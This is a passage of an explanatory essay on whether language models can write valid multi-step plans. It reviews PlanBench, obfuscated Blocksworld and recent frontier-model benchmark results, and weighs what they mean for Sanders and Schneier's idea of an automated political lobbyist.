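# Multi-step planning by language models, and what it implies for automated political strategy

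## The claim, and what counts as a plan

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Researchers have asked whether they can also plan, which means taking a description of a situation and a goal and writing down a series of actions that leads from one to the other, with each action possible when its turn comes. The answer matters for robots and software. It also matters for politics, because a lobbying campaign is a long series of steps that depend on one another, and working them out currently takes experienced and expensive people.

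Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argued in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (March 2023) that an automated lobbyist was within reach. The essay is about microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways a reader would not expect. As an example of a well-hidden interest, they describe a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. The bill appealed to privacy advocates, but according to Sanders and Schneier, Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

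### Three components and a hedged sentence

Sanders and Schneier sketch a system with three components. A proposal writer, a language model with extra training on past amendments and their bills, would produce small changes to legal text and estimate whether a human reader would see that a change mattered. It might produce millions of amendments. An impact assessor would estimate what each one was worth to particular companies, for instance by projecting their returns under several tax or regulatory scenarios, and pick the few most profitable. Its estimates could also serve as the score for training the proposal writer. A lobbying strategist would then work out which actions would get the chosen amendments into law. Human lobbyists would still have to provide the access and the money.

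The remark about planning comes in the passage on the impact assessor, not the one on the strategist. The difficulty there is turning the prose of a draft amendment into the numbers and categories an economic model needs. Sanders and Schneier note that AI systems had already learned to recognise clinical details in doctors' notes, and that language models looked fairly good at picking out financial information in transcripts of investor calls. They add that the models "may even be capable of writing out multi-step plans" from descriptions in free text, and call this an open challenge in the field. The remark is an aside about how much structure a model can extract from prose, and little else in the essay depends on it. Sanders and Schneier do not report there that any model had planned a lobbying campaign.

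Sanders and Schneier base their case for the strategist on predictive models, which treat legislators and lobbyists as points in a network and learn from past cases how a message or a contribution changes a vote. Their main political evidence is McKay's study of 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009, and of the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. McKay traced some lobbyists' comments directly into the text of amendments, and she found that groups' contributions to particular senators on the committee raised the amendments' chances of passing. Sanders and Schneier conclude that computer models can predict an amendment's likely fate. That may well be right, at least for committees like the one McKay studied. But a lobbyist who learns that an amendment has a 40 percent chance of passing still does not know whom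 to call first, or what to prepare before the call. Sanders and Schneier move from such estimates to a "blueprint" within a few paragraphs, but getting from one to the other would require planning.

Their descriptions of how far the technology had developed also vary. Early in the essay they write that existing tools "can tackle all three" tasks, but by the end of the passage on the strategist they call full-scale use "theoretical, but plausible". A month earlier, in *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, they had called their political-strategy AI "still-hypothetical". The weaker wording fits their evidence better. Of the three components, the proposal writer has the strongest case for already existing. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, argue that AI is already writing law because this takes only one legislator or assistant who uses a generative model while drafting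 a bill. But drafting is one step in a campaign, and probably the one that requires the least planning.

### The January essay and Bender's objection

The argument was older than the March essay. In *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, Sanders and Schneier recall that they first wrote about AI hacking of the democratic process in 2021, when the idea seemed far-fetched. They applied it to ChatGPT and lobbying in January 2023 in *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* (Sanders and Schneier, 2023), a New York Times essay that Schneier reposted on his blog as *AI and Political Lobbying* (2023). There they worried less about floods of machine-written comments than about text generation combined with precise targeting. A system that understood political networks, they wrote, could find the member of Congress with the most leverage over a policy. It could target undecided representatives on the committees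 in charge, then shift its resources to members of the majority party as a bill moved towards a floor vote. This is the closest either essay comes to a worked-out sequence of actions, and Sanders and Schneier wrote it themselves, based on what human lobbyists already do. They thought AI would add speed and low cost, across many bills and states at once. They conceded that carrying out even the best strategy would still take insiders and money.

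Schneier later noted on his blog's copy of the January essay that Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, had a critique of it. Bender gave her general view of ChatGPT that month in *The ChatGPT Awakens* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), an episode of the podcast she hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They recorded it five days after the Times published the essay, and they discuss ChatGPT in general but not lobbying. Bender calls the program a text synthesis machine and holds that a language model cannot understand language. She makes one narrow exception for other kinds of software, saying that a voice assistant that turns on the radio when asked has understood in a very limited sense. She also warns about polished output. In one of her examples, a user was delighted with ChatGPT's conversion of a running pace from minutes per mile to minutes per kilometre and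 did not notice that the answer was wrong.

Bender has since objected to the vocabulary of such claims as well. In *This is What Algo-cracy Looks Like*, Hanna and Bender (2025) discuss a newspaper essay in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Andrew Sorota warn of AI systems becoming "capable of ideological manipulation". Bender answers that automation is not the kind of thing that has capabilities, and she complains elsewhere in the episode that people in power use algorithms to move accountability away from themselves. Sanders and Schneier come close to her position in *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, where they write that systems like ChatGPT do not think, that people direct them, and that the real threat comes from malicious human actors.

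Her point about understanding counts less against the planning claim than it first seems to. Whether a plan works under stated rules doesn't depend on how its author arrived at it, so a program can check the plan alone. Her warning about polish is more serious. A numbered list of steps can read well and still fail at the fourth step, and a reader who likes the look of the list will probably miss the failure. It therefore helps to define a plan in a way that doesn't depend on how it reads.

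### A planning task, defined

Suppose a trade association wants a legislative committee to take up an amendment at its next meeting. Someone has to draft the text, a committee member has to sponsor it, and the association has to file it before a deadline. This procedure is invented and much simpler than a real one.

A planning task consists of states, actions, a starting state, and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. The amendment task can be described with six facts: the filing window is open, the meeting has begun, the text exists, a sponsor has agreed, the amendment is on file, and the amendment is before the committee. Only the first is true at the start, and the goal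 is to make the last one true.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the text | none | the text exists |
| Secure a sponsor | the text exists | a sponsor has agreed |
| File the amendment | the text exists; a sponsor has agreed; the window is open | the amendment is on file |
| Wait for the meeting | the window is open | the meeting has begun; the window is no longer open |
| Offer the amendment | the amendment is on file; a sponsor has agreed; the meeting has begun | the amendment is before the committee |

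In symbols, each action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set of facts it deletes, del(*a*). The action is possible in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and taking it produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ meant to lead from the starting state *s*₀ to the goal *G*. The plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes (pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁) and the last state meets the goal (*G* ⊆ *s*ₙ).

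One valid plan is to draft the amendment, secure a sponsor, file, wait, and then offer the amendment. Drafting has no preconditions. Once the text exists, the association can secure a sponsor, and with the text, a sponsor and an open window, it can file. Waiting closes the window and brings the meeting, and by then every condition for offering the amendment is met.

Swapping two steps gives the order draft, secure a sponsor, wait, file, offer. The first three actions can be carried out, but the fourth can't, because filing needs the window open and waiting has closed it. The plan is invalid even though it contains the same five sensible actions, and a busy person skimming the two lists could easily take either for the right one. Five actions can be ordered in 120 ways, and in this task exactly one is valid.

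The definition makes strong assumptions. The planner knows the starting state completely, each action always has the effects in the table, and nothing changes unless the planner acts. Because of the last assumption, "wait" has to be listed as an action, whereas in a real legislature the deadline passes whatever the association does. Researchers accept these simplifications because they make planning problems exact enough for a computer to solve and check.

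The standard notation for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers devised in 1998 so that rival planning programs could compete on the same tasks. A PDDL problem normally comes in two files. One describes the domain, meaning the kinds of fact and action that exist; the other lists the objects, the starting state and the goal of one particular problem. A legislature's procedure would go in the domain file, and this association's bill, committee and meeting in the problem file. The filing action could look like this, where names with question marks stand for whichever amendment and member are in play:

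```
(:action file
  :parameters (?a - amendment ?m - member)
  :precondition (and (drafted ?a) (agreed ?m ?a) (window-open))
  :effect (filed ?a))
```

A classical planner is a search program that finds plans for problems written in a notation such as PDDL. In its simplest form, it lists the actions possible in the starting state, computes the state each would produce, and repeats this from each new state until one meets the goal. The six facts in the example allow 64 combinations, but the association can reach only nine of them. Three of those nine are dead ends, in which the meeting has begun with nothing on file. Larger problems have far too many states to list, so planners use quick estimates of the remaining distance to the goal to choose which states to explore first. If a planner searches every reachable state without meeting the goal, this proves that no valid plan exists, but a language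 model's failure to produce a plan does not.

A validator checks a plan that someone else has written, which is easier than writing one. It begins at the starting state, takes the actions one at a time, tests each action's preconditions and updates the state, then compares the final state with the goal. Given the swapped plan, it would stop at the fourth step and report that the window was closed. The result doesn't depend on whether a planner, a person or a language model wrote the plan, or how fluently. This makes a validator a good answer to Bender's worry about polish, but only within limits, because it checks a plan against the rules in the file. If the committee also required a cost estimate with every amendment and nobody had put that in the table, the plan would pass the check and the clerk would still turn the association away.

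### The sponsor's answer

The second row of the table has a worse problem. It gives "Secure a sponsor" the effect that a sponsor has agreed, but the association can only ask for agreement, whereas it can draft a text itself. If the row is corrected to "ask a member", with the effect that the member has received the request, then no action in the table makes "a sponsor has agreed" true. So filing can never go ahead, and a classical planner would correctly report that the task has no solution.

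One solution is to put the agreement back into the plan as an assumption. The plan is then valid if the member agrees, and the only uncertainty is whether they will. Another is to attach a forecast, which is an estimate of how likely something is, such as a 60 percent chance that a particular member agrees. The association can use the forecast to decide whether asking is worth the trouble. But a forecast gives no sequence of actions, so the plan still doesn't cover what to do if the member refuses.

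A strategy covers that case, because it is a plan with a next step for each way other people may respond. The association asks the first member and files if she agrees. If she declines, it asks a second member and files if he agrees. Suppose the second member would agree half the time after the first had refused, and there is time to ask both before the deadline. The chance of getting a sponsor then rises from 60 percent to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 percent. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why the association needs both forecasts, to decide whom to ask first, and branches, to have a next step if that member declines. The strategy can still fail, because both members may decline.

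The example also stops at an easy goal. The association presumably wants the amendment to become law, and getting it before a committee is an early step. Each later step depends on other people's decisions, such as the votes of the committee and then of the full chamber, and rival groups may be trying to talk the sponsor out of it. Most of what a lobbyist would call strategy concerns how these other people will act, which is where the classical definition helps least. Calculating the likelihood that a contribution of a given size will flip a legislator's vote, as Sanders and Schneier describe, is forecasting, but the blueprint they expect from their lobbying strategist would have to be a strategy.

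### Five premises

With these terms in place, the claim that language models could run political strategy comes down to five premises, which need separate evidence.

1. Language models write valid plans. When someone has stated every action, precondition and effect, the model's sequence should pass a validator. PlanBench, a collection of formal planning problems for language models, tests this directly.
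2. They can do so from free text. Nobody hands a lobbyist a table like the one above. A model would have to recover it from committee rules, memos and emails, and one missing precondition is enough to spoil the result.
3. They can carry plans out and revise them. The model would have to send the draft, notice that the sponsor has stopped replying, and change course while the window is still open.
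4. They can predict how policymakers respond. Without reasonable forecasts a strategy has branches and no good way to choose among them.
5. They can obtain what a campaign needs beyond text, chiefly access to officials and money.

Some of the premises are easier to do without than others. If models are poor at writing valid plans, a classical planner could do the search for them, provided that the model could supply an accurate formal description. The argument would then depend mostly on the second premise. A planner cannot make up for a bad guess about what a committee chair will do. A human lobbyist could carry out the plan and supply the contacts and money.

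The number of premises that must hold therefore depends on the claim. All five would have to hold for a system to run a campaign without people, but Sanders and Schneier did not claim that AI could do this. They wrote that the AI tools they envisaged could not supply access or financing, and they expected human lobbyists to refine the computer's strategies. They predicted that AI assistance would enlarge the advantages of people who are already influential and wealthy. For that to happen, models would only have to draft, plan and forecast well enough to save those people's lobbyists time.

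## Writing valid plans when every rule is stated

The first of the five premises, that models write valid plans when all the rules are stated, is the easiest to test because a validator can check hundreds of plans automatically. Early models mostly failed. The best recent ones solve about as many competition problems as good classical planners, although results vary a lot between models and test sets.

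### Plans that only sounded right

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022), one of the earlier experiments, collected plans for 88 household chores from several models. For each plan, a model received the chore's name and one worked example, with no extra training. Ten human annotators judged whether each plan would get the chore done. The researchers also ran the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions such as walking and opening, to check whether each step was possible at that point in the plan.

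Annotators approved plans from the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, 77.9 percent of the time, and plans written by people 70.1 percent of the time. But VirtualHome could execute only 7.8 percent of GPT-3's plans, compared with all of the human ones.

Both comparisons are somewhat skewed because the people wrote their plans in a graphical interface that allowed only a fixed set of actions, while GPT-3's steps could be worded freely. This freedom raised the annotators' approval of GPT-3's plans but made fewer of them executable in the simulator, which has no single action for a sensible step like "microwave the chocolate milk". When Huang and colleagues replaced each of GPT-3's phrases with the closest of 47,522 permitted steps, 73 percent of the plans became executable, but the annotators' approval fell to 66 percent. The researchers also noticed that annotators sometimes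 accepted smaller models' plans that left out obvious steps, possibly because the annotators overlooked those steps too.

So human approval was a poor guide to whether a plan would run. The experiment did not test how well GPT-3 could plan when given the available actions and what each one required.

### Blocks on a table

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) puts the rules in the prompt and uses problems from the International Planning Competition, a long-running contest between planning programs. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the paper's authors, became the best-known sceptic about planning by language models.

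The main domain is Blocksworld. Coloured blocks sit on a table or on each other, and a hand can hold one block at a time. The four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting it down, unstacking it from another block, and stacking it on another block. The hand can only take a block with nothing on top of it. The goal is an arrangement, such as the orange block sitting on the red one.

A program generates the prompts by filling in English sentence templates from the PDDL files, so they all follow the same wording. Each prompt gives the four actions and their restrictions, then a solved example, then a new starting position and goal. The model writes one action per line, and a second program converts the lines back into PDDL for a validator to check.

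In one printed sample, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moves the yellow block and then the red block to the table, and stacks the orange block on the red one. This six-action plan is valid. Four actions would have been enough, since the red block didn't need to move, but the plan-generation test accepts any valid plan. PlanBench has seven other tests, such as replanning after an unexpected change, and about 26,250 prompts in all. Most of the argument since then has been about plan generation.

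In February 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues reported in an early version of their companion study that models of the GPT-3 generation produced valid plans only about 3 percent of the time. Sanders and Schneier published their remark about multi-step plans the following month. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), the fuller version of the study, added GPT-4. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 wrote 206 valid plans when the prompt included a worked example and 210 when it didn't, or about 35 percent either way. With an example, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, wrote 37 valid plans and GPT-3 wrote 6. In Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and aeroplane, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 problems.

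Neither extra training nor more careful prompting helped much. After training on 1,000 other solved Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 solved 122 of the 600. Showing GPT-4 an example that spelled out the state before and after every action raised its score only to 214. Even when the researchers marked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans more leniently, ignoring every precondition and every effect that makes a fact false, about 39 percent of the plans still missed the goal, so many of the failures involved more than putting steps in the wrong order.

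For comparison, the researchers asked 50 people to solve one randomly chosen Blocksworld problem each, giving them the same description and a worked example. Thirty-nine (78 percent) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The sample is small, but the gap between 78 percent and GPT-4's 35 percent is too wide to be chance.

A second experiment is closer to the use that Sanders and Schneier had in mind, in which AI saves a professional's time. Forty-eight participants could see a plan suggested by GPT-4, and 49 worked alone. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, time taken or mental effort. Three of the assisted participants accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their own plan. A model that fails on most problems seems to help very little, at least on puzzles that most people can already solve.

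### The same problems under other names

The companion study also tested obfuscated versions of Blocksworld, called Mystery Blocksworld. In the "deceptive" version, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", being on the table becomes "planet" and having an empty hand becomes "harmony". A "randomised" version uses arbitrary strings of letters and digits instead. The rules don't change, so each problem has the same solutions and is no harder for a classical planner. Drew McDermott, one of the designers of PDDL, had introduced such domains into the planning competition in 1998 to check that the planners didn't depend on knowing a particular domain.

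Without a worked example, GPT-4's score fell from 210 problems to 1 on the deceptive version and 0 on the randomised one. With a worked example, it solved 26 and 12 respectively. Its best result on either version was 54 out of 600, when the example spelled out every state.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that whatever success the models had came from matching patterns in familiar text. They argued that a model that worked out from the stated rules what each action does should plan just as well under new names, while a model that adapted stacking plans from its training data would no longer be able to recall them. Two smaller observations fit this explanation. When the researchers used a different worked example, InstructGPT-3, an earlier model, often failed on problems it had previously solved. GPT-4 also did about half as well when the same rules were written in PDDL instead of English.

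The most persuasive evidence came a year later. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the Mystery problems along with a list translating each strange word back into its Blocksworld meaning. GPT-4 was good at translation and could solve a third of the ordinary problems. If it could combine the two skills, it should have solved close to a third of the Mystery problems, but it solved 10 percent.

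Kambhampati and his colleagues divide real-world planning into two jobs. The first is to find out what actions are available, what they require and what they lead to, which takes broad knowledge. The second is to choose and order those actions so that none interferes with another. Language models, they argue, have plenty of the knowledge for the first job but do badly at the second. When a model appears to have planned a wedding, it is usually because the steps interfere with each other very little or because the reader overlooks mistakes. By this account, a lobbying plan from GPT-4 would have included many of the things lobbyists do, but could not have been trusted to schedule them in time for the filing deadline.

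The human participants only saw the ordinary version of Blocksworld, so the argument has no human comparison for the obfuscated version. People would probably also make more mistakes if they had to "feast" one object from another while keeping track of "harmony", which wouldn't mean they can't reason. A moderate drop under obfuscation is therefore weak evidence of retrieval. GPT-4's drop, from 210 to 1, was so large that the missing comparison hardly matters, but it matters more for later models, whose drops are smaller.

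### What o1 changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its o1 reasoning model, in September 2024, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati ran it on PlanBench within about a week. When earlier models were given at most one plain worked example in the prompt, the best score on ordinary Blocksworld was 62.6 percent, by Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, and none of those they tested reached 5 percent on the Mystery version.

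| Set of 600 problems | Valid plans by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 587 (97.8%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld (deceptive names) | 317 (52.8%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld (random strings) | 224 (37.3%) |

Some of the difference between the last two rows may come from the format, since the researchers wrote the random-string problems in PDDL and the deceptive ones in English. But o1-preview's 224 valid plans on problems made of meaningless strings are hard to explain if it only recalled familiar text, and Valmeekam and colleagues did not try to explain them that way. They had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but they wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an approximate reasoner. They guessed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it which chains of reasoning work.

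On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview's success rate fell to 24 percent. Running it on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second each.

The researchers also tested o1-preview on 100 ordinary Blocksworld problems to which they had added a condition that made the goal impossible. It stated that 27 had no solution, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full plan that could not work for the other 54. On the random-string version, it recognised 16 percent of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5 percent of the solvable ones impossible. A trade association deciding whether to spend money on an amendment would want to know if the rules made passage impossible, and o1-preview's answer would have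 been of little use.

### 360 new tasks

PlanBench's problems are tiny by the standards of planning research. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in November 2025 for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and a 2026 revision of the paper includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total, so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data. The new tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some of the plans run to more than a thousand steps.

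Each model received the domain and task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and the researchers counted a task as solved only if the plan passed the validator VAL. For comparison, they ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. These were LAMA, a common baseline in this research, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The researchers scored each model and planner by coverage, the number of tasks for which it found a valid plan.

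GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Among the planners, LAMA solved 204, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task in an obfuscated form, replacing all names with random strings. In that form, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 solved none, GPT-5 solved 152 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, while the planners' scores stayed the same.

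Corrêa and colleagues reasonably present the GPT figures as a trend across generations, but most of the rise came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The versions they tested date from April and August 2025. The likely cause, they also think, is that GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 is not. The figures are therefore better evidence of the effect of that change in training than of how quickly planning improves from year to year.

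| Domain | What a plan has to do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | have robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
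| Rovers | have planetary rovers collect samples and send data | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, which have repetitive plans. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do particularly well on such tasks. Without those domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156 tasks, fewer than all three planners, which solved 158, 171 and 181. In Rovers it solved 16 tasks, while LAMA solved 34. In Miconic it missed nine tasks, while all three planners solved every one. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Pushing one there is a mistake similar to missing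 the filing deadline in the amendment example. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of the Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved about half.

The overall margin, eleven tasks out of 360, is also small enough to be luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks after the researchers removed the meaningful names, which shouldn't help, so differences of that size within a domain probably arise by chance. Someone who chose the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The word "rival" in the paper's title seems about right for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

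### Retrieval or reasoning, again

The results on obfuscated tasks, in which random strings replace the names, matter more to the dispute than the totals do. GPT-4 had lost nearly all its solved tasks when the names changed. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China, lost 41 percent (157 to 93), GPT-5 lost 26 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6 percent. A model that needed familiar words to find a plan could not have solved 231 of these tasks.

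Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it often recognised the domain despite the obfuscation, for instance by noticing that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It did this consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four domains. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because obfuscation reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 where it recognised the domain and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. If recognition were the explanation, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

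This is good evidence, but it may rest on an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), which also tests a Gemini model on Blocksworld, notes that Google's public interface returns only a summary of that reasoning. If Corrêa and colleagues read the same kind of summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognised a domain without this appearing in the summary.

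A model can also solve new tasks with methods it learned from other people's solutions, and the eight domains were public before the test. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used a well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and building the goal from there. This required keeping track of hundreds of blocks, which is more than retrieval in the sense Kambhampati and colleagues meant in 2023. But it doesn't show how well the model would do in a domain with no published method, such as the internal rules of most committees.

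Renaming the terms in a problem still makes some models worse at planning. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms of Blocksworld a few at a time while keeping the rules and the shortest plans the same. The tested model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with no terms renamed to 40 percent with all of them renamed. The model wrote more plans with garbled or impossible actions, but never declined to answer.

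Obfuscation is in one respect a harsher test than political work, where a word like "amendment" would not normally be replaced with a random string. But meaningful names can also mislead. Suppose one chamber lets members file amendments after a meeting has begun and another doesn't. A model that relies on what "filing" usually involves may follow the wrong chamber's rule even though the prompt states the right one. PlanBench writes the rules into every prompt for a similar reason, to test whether a model will respect restrictions it has not met before.

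### Other tests of recent models

Other researchers have tested recent models on PlanBench problems and gotten conflicting results. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent across four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and an obfuscated version of Logistics, with no help from other software. GPT-5.4 did much worse when prompted in the same direct way. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models planned directly on 600 Mystery problems, GPT-4o solved none, GPT-5.2 solved 6.2 percent and Claude 4.6 solved 60.5 percent.

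The GPT-5.2 figure is odd next to the results of Corrêa and colleagues, in which the older GPT-5 solved 12 of 45 obfuscated Blocksworld tasks drawn from a far harder range. It would be surprising if the newer model were so much worse at stacking five blocks. The most likely explanation is that the models did different amounts of reasoning before answering, which users can often adjust. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks than on the ordinary ones, and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With a lower limit, it would presumably have solved fewer. The studies also used different prompts and formats, so a planning score is of little use for judging a model unless the test conditions are reported with it.

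### What 245 out of 360 proves

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, about a third, and Scorpion Maidu failed on 126. Many of these tasks are enormous, and a campaign written out in PDDL would probably be smaller than most of them, so the failure rate is less of a concern than the form the failures take. A classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing, while a language model usually returns a plan anyway. Corrêa and colleagues rightly excluded invalid plans when they measured coverage, but a user without a validator couldn't tell which plans were invalid.

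The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. A plan that wastefully took apart every stack of blocks before building anything still counted as a success. In politics each extra step uses up time or a favour, so an association that gets one committee meeting a month would care a great deal about finding the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues note that this is a fundamentally harder problem, and that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

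Coverage also doesn't measure whether a model recognises that a goal is out of reach. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 tasks in English with every rule stated, and made ten of them impossible. The tasks covered five domains, two of them new. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it had to write the whole plan in advance. Across the experiments, models recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10 percent of their attempts. One of the four models was the older and fairly small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the strongest current models may well do better.

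Longer reasoning may not fix this by itself. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Larger size and longer reasoning made models better at judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, but helped much less with judging whether a given situation could ever come about. A model needs that last skill to notice that a goal is impossible. The models tested are small compared with GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

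The expense of running language models is a weaker objection in politics than in planning research. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds when they succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. This would probably rule it out for a warehouse that has to replan every few seconds. But a lobbying firm needs only a handful of plans a month, and even o1-preview's 2024 price of $42 per hundred problems would be trivial beside a lobbyist's fee.

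The biggest limitation is that every task in the main experiment was written in PDDL. If someone wrote PDDL files for a committee's procedure, Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably find a valid plan, and it would easily solve the five-step amendment example. But anyone with those files could also run a classical planner on an ordinary computer, at almost no cost, and get a plan guaranteed to follow the rules. A language model's planning ability would be more useful to a lobbyist when nobody has written the rules in PDDL, and Corrêa and colleagues did not test that case.

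## Why long plans fail

A plan can fail simply because it is long. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the plan. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the five-step amendment plan would succeed 95 percent of the time, but a plan of 69 steps would succeed about half the time. At 99.9 percent, a plan of about 693 steps would succeed half the time.

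Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give *H*, the length of plan that a model completes with a chosen success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth makes the feasible length of a plan about ten times greater. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it can make a 500-step plan feasible. This arithmetic is consistent with the exponential growth that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has measured in the length of software tasks models can complete, since each doubling of feasible length requires a smaller gain in per-step accuracy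 than the last.

Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration. They state that it assumes every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

### What the formula leaves out

Mistakes may not be independent. In an extreme case, a model could get every step right on 99 problems in 100 and every step wrong on the other one. Its average accuracy per step would still be 99 percent, but it would complete 99 percent of plans at any length. Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, and then plans fail sooner than the formula predicts.

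Models can also detect and repair their mistakes. If a model errs at one step in 100 but repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 ruins the plan, and the length at which a plan has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. But a model can repair a mistake only if it detects the mistake and recovery is still possible.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long plans began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. Most of the argument was about two of the puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes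 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was almost perfect at five disks in its reasoning mode. The models began to fail at around eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger towers. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers.

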